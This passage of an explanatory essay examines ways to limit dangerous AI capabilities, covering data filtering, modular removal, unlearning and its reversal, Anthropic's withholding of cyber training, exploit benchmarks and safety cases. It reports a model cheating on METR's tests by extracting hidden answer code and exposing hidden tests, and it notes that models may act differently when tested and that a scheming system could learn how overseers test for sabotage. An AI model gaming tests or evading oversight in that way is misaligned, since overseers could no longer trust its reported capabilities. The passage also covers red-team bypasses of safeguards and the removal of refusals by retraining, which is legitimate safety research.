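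The most realistic detailed test used models with 800 million parameters. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering had, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. The removal also withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method called MaxEnt.

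The general network can also learn from text about a restricted subject, and in this test it learned from about half of that text. Training it on more of the text makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but the model also retains more knowledge of the subject when the module is off.

Roland and colleagues score each model by how long an ordinary model has to train to reach the same performance, so a score of 0.5 means it matches an ordinary model halfway through training. When they removed the labels from half of the training text, GRAM scored 0.60 on the switched-off subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM was clearly better, but it still left the model with substantial knowledge of those subjects, since an ordinary model has usually learned a good deal by 60% of the way through training.

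Roland and colleagues repeated the main comparison on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this time keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. They were still better at those subjects than smaller models with the same subjects removed, according to the team's summary on Anthropic's research blog.

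A bound sets an absolute limit on a capability. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at level 5 in virology. A very large model trained without virology papers might be far worse at virology than the same model trained with them, and still reach level 5 through its general knowledge of biology. So evidence that removing data works better for larger models doesn't show that those models will stay under a fixed limit.

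Whether larger models seem more durable also depends on how researchers measure durability. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same small amount of text, about half a million tokens, and the larger models recovered less. Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore a model fully, as a share of its original training. By that measure, larger models were easier to restore, although filtered models were still harder to restore than unlearned ones.

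*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues do not know how the method interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, which might strengthen or weaken the separation between capabilities. They also accept that two capabilities that overlap substantially may be impossible to separate by any method.

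*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related design that assigns neurons to individual sources, such as single Wikipedia articles, so that a developer can switch off what the model memorised from each one. This could help when one source causes a problem, but it is less obviously suited to a capability that a model builds up from thousands of sources.

### Unlearning after training

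A developer has to plan filtering, masking or GRAM before training, but can apply unlearning to a model that already exists. RMU, the unlearning method in Shilov and colleagues' comparison, came out in 2024 together with the WMDP questions. It adjusts the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text moves towards a random direction, while trying to keep its activity on ordinary text unchanged. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the hazardous subject comes up.

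Unlearning can look better than filtering when models are tested immediately afterwards. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU, an unlearning method, made models much worse at medical text than filtering did. But when they fine-tuned their largest models on medical text, the unlearned model needed about a thirteenth as much text to recover as the filtered model trained with placeholders. Someone who tested the models only before this fine-tuning would have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

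*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge instead of removing it, and is not much more robust than ordinary safety training. Modest further training can restore much of the knowledge, sometimes even when the new text is unrelated to the subject. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that information given during a conversation can also restore it.

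Researchers have proposed two related explanations for why unlearning can be reversed. The survey describes work suggesting that common methods leave a model in a state where small changes to its parameters are enough to undo the unlearning. One remedy is to simulate the most damaging small changes during unlearning and train the model to withstand them. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) instead attributes the reversal to false suppressors, which means that the model learns to hold back the old knowledge without losing it.

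*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure* proposes a method that limits such suppression, and reports better resistance to retraining with almost no loss of general ability. These results are encouraging, but how far they can be trusted depends on how thoroughly the method has been attacked. O'Brien and colleagues say of their own tests that a failed attack shows only that this attack failed, and that a better one might succeed.

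In 2025, Lee and colleagues made unlearning last longer by using distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. They unlearned a subject in one model, then trained a new model on its outputs. Because the new model learns from those outputs, it has much less chance to pick up knowledge that is only suppressed in the old one. Rathi and Radford report that the results can match those of a model trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee's experiments went up to 500 million parameters and 500 steps of fine-tuning, so they are a much weaker test than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The method is also much less convenient than ordinary unlearning because the developer has to train a new model.

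*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The method would move hazardous knowledge in a finished model into experts that the developer can then remove. This would bring some of the advantages of GRAM to existing models without training a new one from scratch, but the method first has to find knowledge that ordinary training has spread across the network.

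Even perfect unlearning would not always give a developer the capability profile it wants. *Position* (2026), a paper about the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defines success as producing the same model that training without the data would have produced. If the data also helped the model learn something useful, that ability has to go too. By this definition, a developer who removes the literature on poisons but keeps all the chemistry skill it taught has suppressed that material instead of unlearning it.

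For the drug-discovery assistant, suppression may be what its makers want, because they need its knowledge of chemistry. Suppression might also be good enough against ordinary users if the company keeps the model on its own computers, where outsiders can't retrain it. But the limits on a Bounded AI are supposed to hold even if the system works against its overseers. Hiding knowledge is a weak way to enforce such a limit, particularly if the company keeps training the model, which may accidentally uncover what was hidden.

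### Facts a model can work out or look up

A model may also learn a subject from text that a document filter would miss. Rathi and Radford describe how GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short phrases in its English training documents. Filtering tokens helps here because it can remove the phrases and keep the rest of each document.

Filtering the training data wouldn't help if no single passage contained the fact being withheld. In a 2024 experiment known as *Connecting the Dots*, researchers trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris by combining examples that each looked harmless and did not name it. Such inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models. Rathi and Radford likewise accept that some text improves a capability without containing knowledge that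 their classifier would recognise.

So far, the models in these experiments have not overcome filtering by inferring what was removed. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on a great deal of general science, yet scored no better than chance on one version of the hazardous questions. But these were small models answering factual questions directly. A frontier model that can reason for hours might work out much more from the same general science. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question on LessWrong, asks whether removal will still help once models can rederive whatever is missing. If general intelligence is a single algorithm, as some alignment researchers believe, removal would mainly delay the capability.

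A filtered model can also read the missing facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question, because they could still understand and use facts they hadn't learned in training.

Circuit breaking was more successful. This method further trains a finished model so that its internal activity is scrambled when it processes harmful text. The resulting models resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. Combining circuit breaking with filtering also gave better protection against several other attacks, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the text.

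In a later post on LessWrong, O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, but not to keep working as models become more capable. He wants methods that stop a model with downloadable parameters from reasoning about the subject at all, and thinks finding them will require new science.

How serious this weakness is depends on who is looking for the information. If it is easy to find online, a person can look it up without the model, so *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the model would add little. A company could even use the weakness by training a model without a dual-use subject and giving only trusted users a database on that subject. But a system working against its overseers may gain a lot from what it reads. The drug-discovery assistant has to search the internet and read new papers, so it could come across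 much of what its makers had filtered out of its training data. They would have to filter its reading too.

### Can the same methods remove a skill?

None of these experiments tried to remove planning, persuasion or autonomy, which are part of the dangerous combinations described earlier. Most removed a body of knowledge, such as medicine or virology. Spanish and Lisp are closer to skills, and masking and GRAM removed much of those too, so the methods aren't limited to isolated facts. But a Spanish sentence or a Lisp program is easy to recognise, and most other text contains neither.

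Persuasion has no such boundary. People try to persuade each other in advertisements and political speeches, but also in novels, emails, court judgments and grant applications. A filter that removed all of this would remove a large part of human writing, including much of what teaches a model to explain things clearly. Planning is just as widespread. A recipe is a plan, and so is the methods section of a chemistry paper, which a laboratory assistant has to understand.

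With absorption, a developer would need to label only the clearest examples of persuasion, and the reserved part of the network could absorb the rest. This may work less well for persuasion than for Spanish, because an advertisement has far less in common with a grant application than one Spanish text has with another. Roland and colleagues also list non-random labelling errors among their open problems, and errors about persuasion are unlikely to be random. People would miss the subtle cases, which may be the most dangerous.

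O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that give another reason for caution. Models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered models, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents. It may fail for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can show these without any particular knowledge. Persuasion probably falls somewhere in between, because it draws on both some specific techniques and a general sense of what people want to hear.

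Some researchers have suggested filtering out narrower material related to misaligned behaviour. Chen and colleagues propose removing AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage and cheating on training objectives. They think this might make a model less capable of such behaviour and less inclined towards it. In another LessWrong post, O'Brien describes early work on measuring how much common training data discusses AI safety, including methods for controlling and testing AI systems. He hopes that researchers can then train models without this material and see how their behaviour changes.

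Such a filter could keep a system from learning useful details, such as how its overseers usually test for sabotage. It would do much less to reduce a general ability to deceive, which a model could also learn from ordinary fiction such as detective stories. The filter may help mainly by forcing a scheming system to work out the missing details itself, which takes time and gives people more chances to notice.

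A developer could also start with only the data a system needs. A chemistry model trained without any conversations would learn little about persuading people. AlphaFold comes close to this, since it was trained on protein data instead of ordinary writing. But an assistant that reads papers and takes instructions needs a good command of language, which models learn from large amounts of general text. Roland and colleagues tested an older design with separate modules for different subjects and no shared general part. It performed poorly when some subjects had little data, because each module had to learn basic language separately.

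Models learn skills from practice as well as from text. After the main phase of training, developers give them practice at writing software, using tools and completing long tasks, which can build the planning and independence that a bound may need to limit. Developers can withhold this practice more easily than they can remove every trace of planning from human writing. Anthropic, for example, chose not to train Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks. A model may still learn part of the missing skill from related practice, such as programming.

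## What happened when a frontier developer held back cyber capability?

Anthropic says it tried to hold back the hacking ability of three models in 2026, including Claude Opus 5. The first was Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, a week after Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that this model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, and that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to lower the model's hacking skill while leaving its other skills alone. It did not explain in the announcement how it did this or how well it worked. Opus 4.7 was also weaker than Mythos Preview in general, so its weaker hacking is not evidence that the experiment succeeded.

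Anthropic took a simpler approach with the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July, stated that the company had intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks. The models may still have learned about computer security from their other training data. Anthropic mentions filtering Opus 5's training data in general terms, but does not claim to have removed text about computer security.

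### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to do this. Making a program crash is often enough to find a flaw. To exploit it, an attacker has to get the crashing program to run instructions of their choice, which usually takes several steps and means getting past defences built to prevent it.

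Defenders mostly need to be good at finding flaws, since they can usually repair a flaw without exploiting it. A model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them would therefore have the kind of uneven capability profile that bounding requires.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the tests with its safeguards switched off, so the scores measure the models' own capabilities.

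Its OSS-Fuzz test covers both skills. It uses about 830 entry points into open-source software from 228 projects. The model has to find a flaw without any hint about where to look, then exploit it as fully as it can. Crashing the program scores 0.2, and taking full control of what it does next scores 1.0. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the targets, about twice as many as Opus 4.8 and almost exactly as many as Mythos 5. But it took full control of only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

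Luck could explain part of the difference between those two small counts, but a test on Firefox 147 gives larger numbers. Anthropic gave the models crashes that an earlier Claude model had found, and asked for an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. In 250 attempts, Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times, Opus 5 131 times and Mythos 5 221 times. The models attacked only the browser's JavaScript engine, without some of the defences that surround it in normal use.

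The Firefox test gave the models flaws to exploit, so it can't show how well they find flaws. Anthropic nevertheless takes the result as further evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding them, because the two earned at least partial marks about equally often (87% and 90% of attempts). A partial mark means that a model had started on an exploit. Of the attempts that got that far, Opus 5 completed 60% and Mythos 5 completed 98%, so Opus 5 mostly fell short in the later steps.

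Opus 5 came closer to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which divides an attack into 16 measurable steps. The targets are 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with several of its defences switched on. When the testers prompted models to keep trying after they gave up early, Opus 5 completed 10.1 steps on average and Mythos 5 completed 10.8. Over all 410 runs, with and without such prompting, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132, while Opus 4.8 had produced two.

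CyScenarioBench, made by the AI security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The simulated networks include defensive monitoring and employees who vary in how careful they are. Anthropic used nine of its challenges, and Opus 5 again scored between the other two models.

The last column of the table gives how far Opus 5 had moved from Opus 4.8's result towards that of Mythos 5.

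| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | About 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

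In the fifth test, ExploitGym, models try to turn 869 known flaws in real software into working exploits. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 and came close to Mythos 5 when each attempt could last two hours. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that Opus 5 fell behind when attempts could last six hours. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so these results deserve somewhat less weight than the others.

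### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had early versions of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. Anthropic reproduces AISI's findings in the system card.

Opus 5 carried out the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network. AISI considers this comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. No model has completed Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, although it completed fewer steps on average. It also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, but got further on average than Mythos 5. Only Mythos Preview has completed Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

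AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them, and that it is about as capable of this as the two Mythos models. Real networks may be harder to attack, because nobody defends AISI's test networks during an attack, and AISI gives the model a starting point and an objective.

Opus 5's disadvantage in exploitation therefore almost vanishes on AISI's ranges. One likely reason is that AISI builds them with common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which an attacker can often use without developing a difficult new exploit. If so, holding back exploit development would protect a well-maintained browser more than a small firm with a neglected network. The firm is the easier target, so a developer who wants to limit damage would also have to hold back planning and independent work. Anthropic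 could hardly do that in a model it sells for long coding jobs.

### What Opus 5 kept

Holding back cyber capability does not seem to have reduced Opus 5's general ability. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, based on internal test results. The later system card for Mythos 5.1 lists Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

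Anthropic reported that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, which includes difficult software engineering tasks, and beat every other model. On CursorBench, another programming test, Opus 5 came within half a percent of the best score by Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, and cost half as much per task. It also beat Opus 4.8 on every one of Anthropic's life sciences tests.

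Opus 5 was clearly worse than Mythos 5 at developing exploits, even though the two models had almost the same general score and both are excellent at programming, a closely related skill. So models with similar general ability can differ a good deal in one dangerous skill, which is encouraging for bounding, whatever caused the difference.

### Did withholding the training cause the gap?

To isolate the effect of cyber training, Anthropic would need a copy of Opus 5 that differed only in that training. Mythos 5 is a poor substitute because it probably differs in many other ways. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, architecture or training methods. The comparison also works only if Mythos 5 received the cyber training that Opus 5 missed, and it may not have, since its predecessor, Mythos Preview, reportedly became an excellent hacker without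 any.

Some of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in exploitation may come from a broader weakness in long, difficult tasks. Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 in biology research, where Anthropic has not described a similar decision to withhold practice, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 still has important limitations on long autonomous research tasks. Developing an exploit can also be long, difficult work, and Opus 5 fell behind on ExploitGym when the models had more time.

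A similar gap separates models from different companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has matched Mythos Preview on some cyber tests, but Epoch AI considers the April version of Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits and says many early tests were too easy to reveal the difference. Two models can therefore look equal on one set of cyber tasks and far apart on another even when neither developer has deliberately limited cyber capability.

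Epoch AI's explanation is also a reason to be cautious about the OSS-Fuzz results. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both found something on about 80% of the targets. If most of the remaining targets are extremely hard, the test could not show which model is better at finding flaws.

Apart from AISI's work, this comparison relies on tests that Anthropic chose and ran, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a model it wants to sell widely is less dangerous than its restricted one. That interest isn't a reason to dismiss the results, especially since Anthropic also published AISI's less flattering conclusion.

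The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is easier to interpret, because Anthropic says it withheld cyber training from both. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) dates the earlier release to 28 May, eight weeks before Opus 5. From one model to the next, complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99, and the success rate on Firefox rose sixfold. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general capability. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, AISI similarly sees cyberattack skills across the field increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

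For a capability bound, that rise matters more than the remaining gap to Mythos 5, because it shows that withholding practice did not set an upper limit. If a regulator had set the limit at Opus 4.8's level of exploitation, Opus 5 would have exceeded it by a wide margin, even though Anthropic had withheld practice from both models. To stay under a fixed limit, a developer would have to do more with each generation, for example by filtering training data or actively reducing the skill, as Anthropic tried with Opus 4.7.

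Anthropic also gave Opus 5 safeguards similar to those on Fable 5, because the model was stronger than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5. The company did not treat the missing training as sufficient protection.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together in June 2026. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as the restricted-access version and Fable 5 as the guarded version for everyone. Both use the same underlying model, so the limit on Fable's hacking is in the joint system, not the model.

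The safeguards work in two stages. A small detector checks Fable's internal activity during every exchange for signs of cyber activity. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block them. If an exchange is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place on most of Anthropic's products.

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the detectors consistently reacted to its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 did almost exactly as well on them as Opus 4.8. For ordinary users, the combined system therefore has an unusually uneven profile, with the general abilities of the most capable model the company had released and the hacking skills of an earlier generation. As long as the safeguards work, they limit exploitation more tightly than the missing training did in Opus 5.

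But the full skill is still in the model, and anyone who gets past the safeguards can use it. Anthropic calls getting past them "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It had outside teams test the similar safeguards on Opus 5. One team completed one of the harmful test tasks after about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to carry over easily to other tasks. Two other teams completed none. A thief could also run a stolen copy of the model without the safeguards. If the model had never learned the skill, the thief would have to train it further to add it.

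The safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. On Frontier-Bench, which consists of ordinary engineering tasks rather than attacks, they intervened in 42% of cases for Fable 5 and 5% for Opus 5, according to thezvi. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that they intervene in fewer than 5% of all Fable 5 sessions. Both figures can be true because most people do not use a model for difficult software engineering, but those who do are interrupted much more often. Fable 5 also blocks most biology research tasks.

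Defenders can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have some of the blocks removed, but they have to apply before they need help. thezvi understood from reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had tried to respond to an attack with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and he was surprised that the company had not obtained an exemption.

Customers also lost some privacy. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days to detect new kinds of attack. Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the company admitted the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, and that customers objected. Anthropic later let companies keep the records on their own cloud services, where its software scans them for signs of sophisticated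 attacks.

Opus 5 has no such requirement for general use, and Anthropic expected its cyber safeguards to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The main change is that the safeguards let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. They still block it from searching compiled programs, a method more common among attackers, who often lack the source code. This policy follows the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them fairly closely. It also suggests that limiting capability and using safeguards can work together, because a developer can block less when the model is worse at turning a flaw into an attack.

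### Later models

Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, widened the gap with Opus 5 in hacking. Anthropic reports in the system card that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests, although the two were nearly level on the general index (162.0 and 160.7). On ExploitBench, without prompts to keep trying, Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 steps, compared with 9.6 for Opus 5. The gap in exploitation had grown somewhat relative to the gap in general ability, though this comparison has the same weaknesses as the one with Mythos 5.

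Anthropic has kept using one model with two sets of safeguards. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) confirms that the latest pair shares an underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks came from imprecise detectors, and the company can reduce them without loosening the limit.

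In September, Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* describes as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work. On a test of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, according to Help Net Security. Opus 5.5 missed almost twice as many, so the gap between the Opus and Mythos models at finding flaws may be somewhat larger than the OSS-Fuzz results suggested. These scores don't show whether Anthropic withheld cyber training from Opus 5.5 too. Either way, a widely available model can now find about four in five of these flaws if someone removes its safeguards.

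## How can anyone check that a system is inside its bounds?

Finding a flaw in a browser or writing a working exploit proves that a model has that capability. But showing that a system is inside a bound requires evidence that it can't reach a certain level, however hard someone tries to get it there. A model's failure on a test is weak evidence of this, because the tester may not have drawn out what the model can do.

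OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, is an example. On a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy to stop refusing and to research biology on the web, and the copy scored higher than human experts.

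A model may fail a test because it refuses, which is easy to spot, or because the prompt is unclear, the tools are clumsy or the time is too short. Elicitation is the effort to overcome these obstacles through better prompts, better tools, more computing time or further training. A low score shows a low capability only if the elicitation was good.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose testers try as hard as they can to elicit a capability, and the model fails all *n* independent trials. If its chance of success on each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*.

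After 300 clean runs, the success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. With 95% confidence, that record shows a failure rate below about three per million miles. The paper concludes that the rate is probably below one per million, but a car that averaged one would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. The paper adds that the result holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

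The formula also accounts for chance but not for poor elicitation. Three hundred runs with a poor prompt give a good estimate of how the model performs with that prompt, but not of how it would perform with a better one.

Bounding combinations of capabilities adds a great deal of work. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, for a total of 1,330 combinations. Testing each one 300 times takes 399,000 runs. If the model had a 1% success rate on every combination, about 65 of them would still show no successes by chance. To be 95% confident in all the limits at once, testers would need just over 1,000 runs per combination, or about 1.35 million in total.

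Testing only the groups of three wouldn't help. A model that fails a task requiring chemistry, planning and persuasion may fail only because it is weak at persuasion, so the failure doesn't show whether it can combine chemistry and planning.

An uneven capability profile leaves far fewer combinations to test, which is an advantage of a Bounded AI over a general-purpose system. If a system is strong in five of the 20 capabilities and too weak in the other 15 for them to contribute to any harm, only 10 pairs and 10 groups of three are left to examine. However, testers first have to establish the 15 weaknesses, and they have to allow for the possibility that a very strong ability makes up for a weak one.

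### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods.

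The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its abilities. Then they trained separate copies for biology and hacking. The biology copy practised with a web browser on several sets of expert questions and on finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. The hacking copy practised on 264 challenges from security competitions.

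The biology copy generally did better than other downloadable models, though Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. The hacking copy improved only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints.

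OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiment and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking.

This is far better evidence of a limit than the released model's scores, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

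The model would solve an estimated 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

Most of the hacking copy's mistakes had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. A bound that depends on these weaknesses is temporary, because developers work hard to remove them from every model they sell as an agent. Within a year, Claude models could carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks.

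The experiment also gives little evidence about combinations of capabilities. Wallace and colleagues did not report on a copy trained for both biology and hacking, and did not try to maximise persuasion.

### Arguing that a system can't do a harm

Test results support a claim of safety only if someone explains how they relate to a real harm. A safety case is a document that provides this explanation, and Aguirre would require one for powerful systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

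An inability case is the kind of safety case that suits bounding best. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as the developer's argument that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the system's goals.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out such a case for hacking. It narrows a broad claim until tests can support it:

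1. The developer lists ways the harm could happen, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technically skilled person without hacking expertise who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure.
2. The developer turns each method into tasks. Here, the attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, so there are separate challenges for finding and exploiting.
3. Testers measure how well the model does, alone or with human help. The results should show that it doesn't raise the attacker to the next level of skill, in this case that of an apprentice security professional.

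Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Dividing an attack into steps helps because the attack fails if any necessary step fails. In this case,

P(attack succeeds) = P(finds a flaw) × P(exploits it, once found).

An attack that requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it can't succeed more often than the exploiting step. Testers can therefore give the model flaws that someone else has found and measure only how often it exploits them. If it succeeds less than 1% of the time, the whole attack will too, however good the model is at finding flaws.

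It is even more useful to find that the system is very weak at a capability many attacks need. 20 capabilities form 1,330 pairs and groups of three, and each capability appears in 190 of them. If a harmful task needs every capability in its group, a very low score on one capability makes all 190 combinations that include it safe.

It is hard to show that the step is necessary. A human accomplice might do it, or the attacker might find a way around it. For instance, Opus 5 was relatively weak at developing exploits, but it still broke into networks that had reused passwords and outdated software. Goemans and colleagues want developers to state such assumptions explicitly as side-claims, which need their own evidence. They also want the case to include defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the conclusion.

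Developers can't list attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues suggest watching for new kinds of attack after release, revising the safety case when one appears and responding quickly. This is sensible, but it means giving up on proving inability before release. It also works badly for downloadable models, which a developer can't take back once people have copied them.

### When the tests run out

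An inability case needs tests that are too hard for the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, has had trouble providing them. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people would need for tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long the model itself can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

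In May 2026, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model scores above 16 hours, METR can tell that it is highly capable but not where its ability ends, which METR would need to know to check a bound.

The next month, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted these attempts.

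| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

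METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model does the work people gave it. But it is a mistake when estimating an upper limit on capability, because it can make the limit too low. A model that breaks into the test has shown some skill at getting round restrictions, and it might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

A 50% success rate is also too high for a safety limit, since a harmful project might need to succeed only once.

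METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score may say more about the test than about the model.

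### Proving limits on effects

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can ever give strong enough assurance. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

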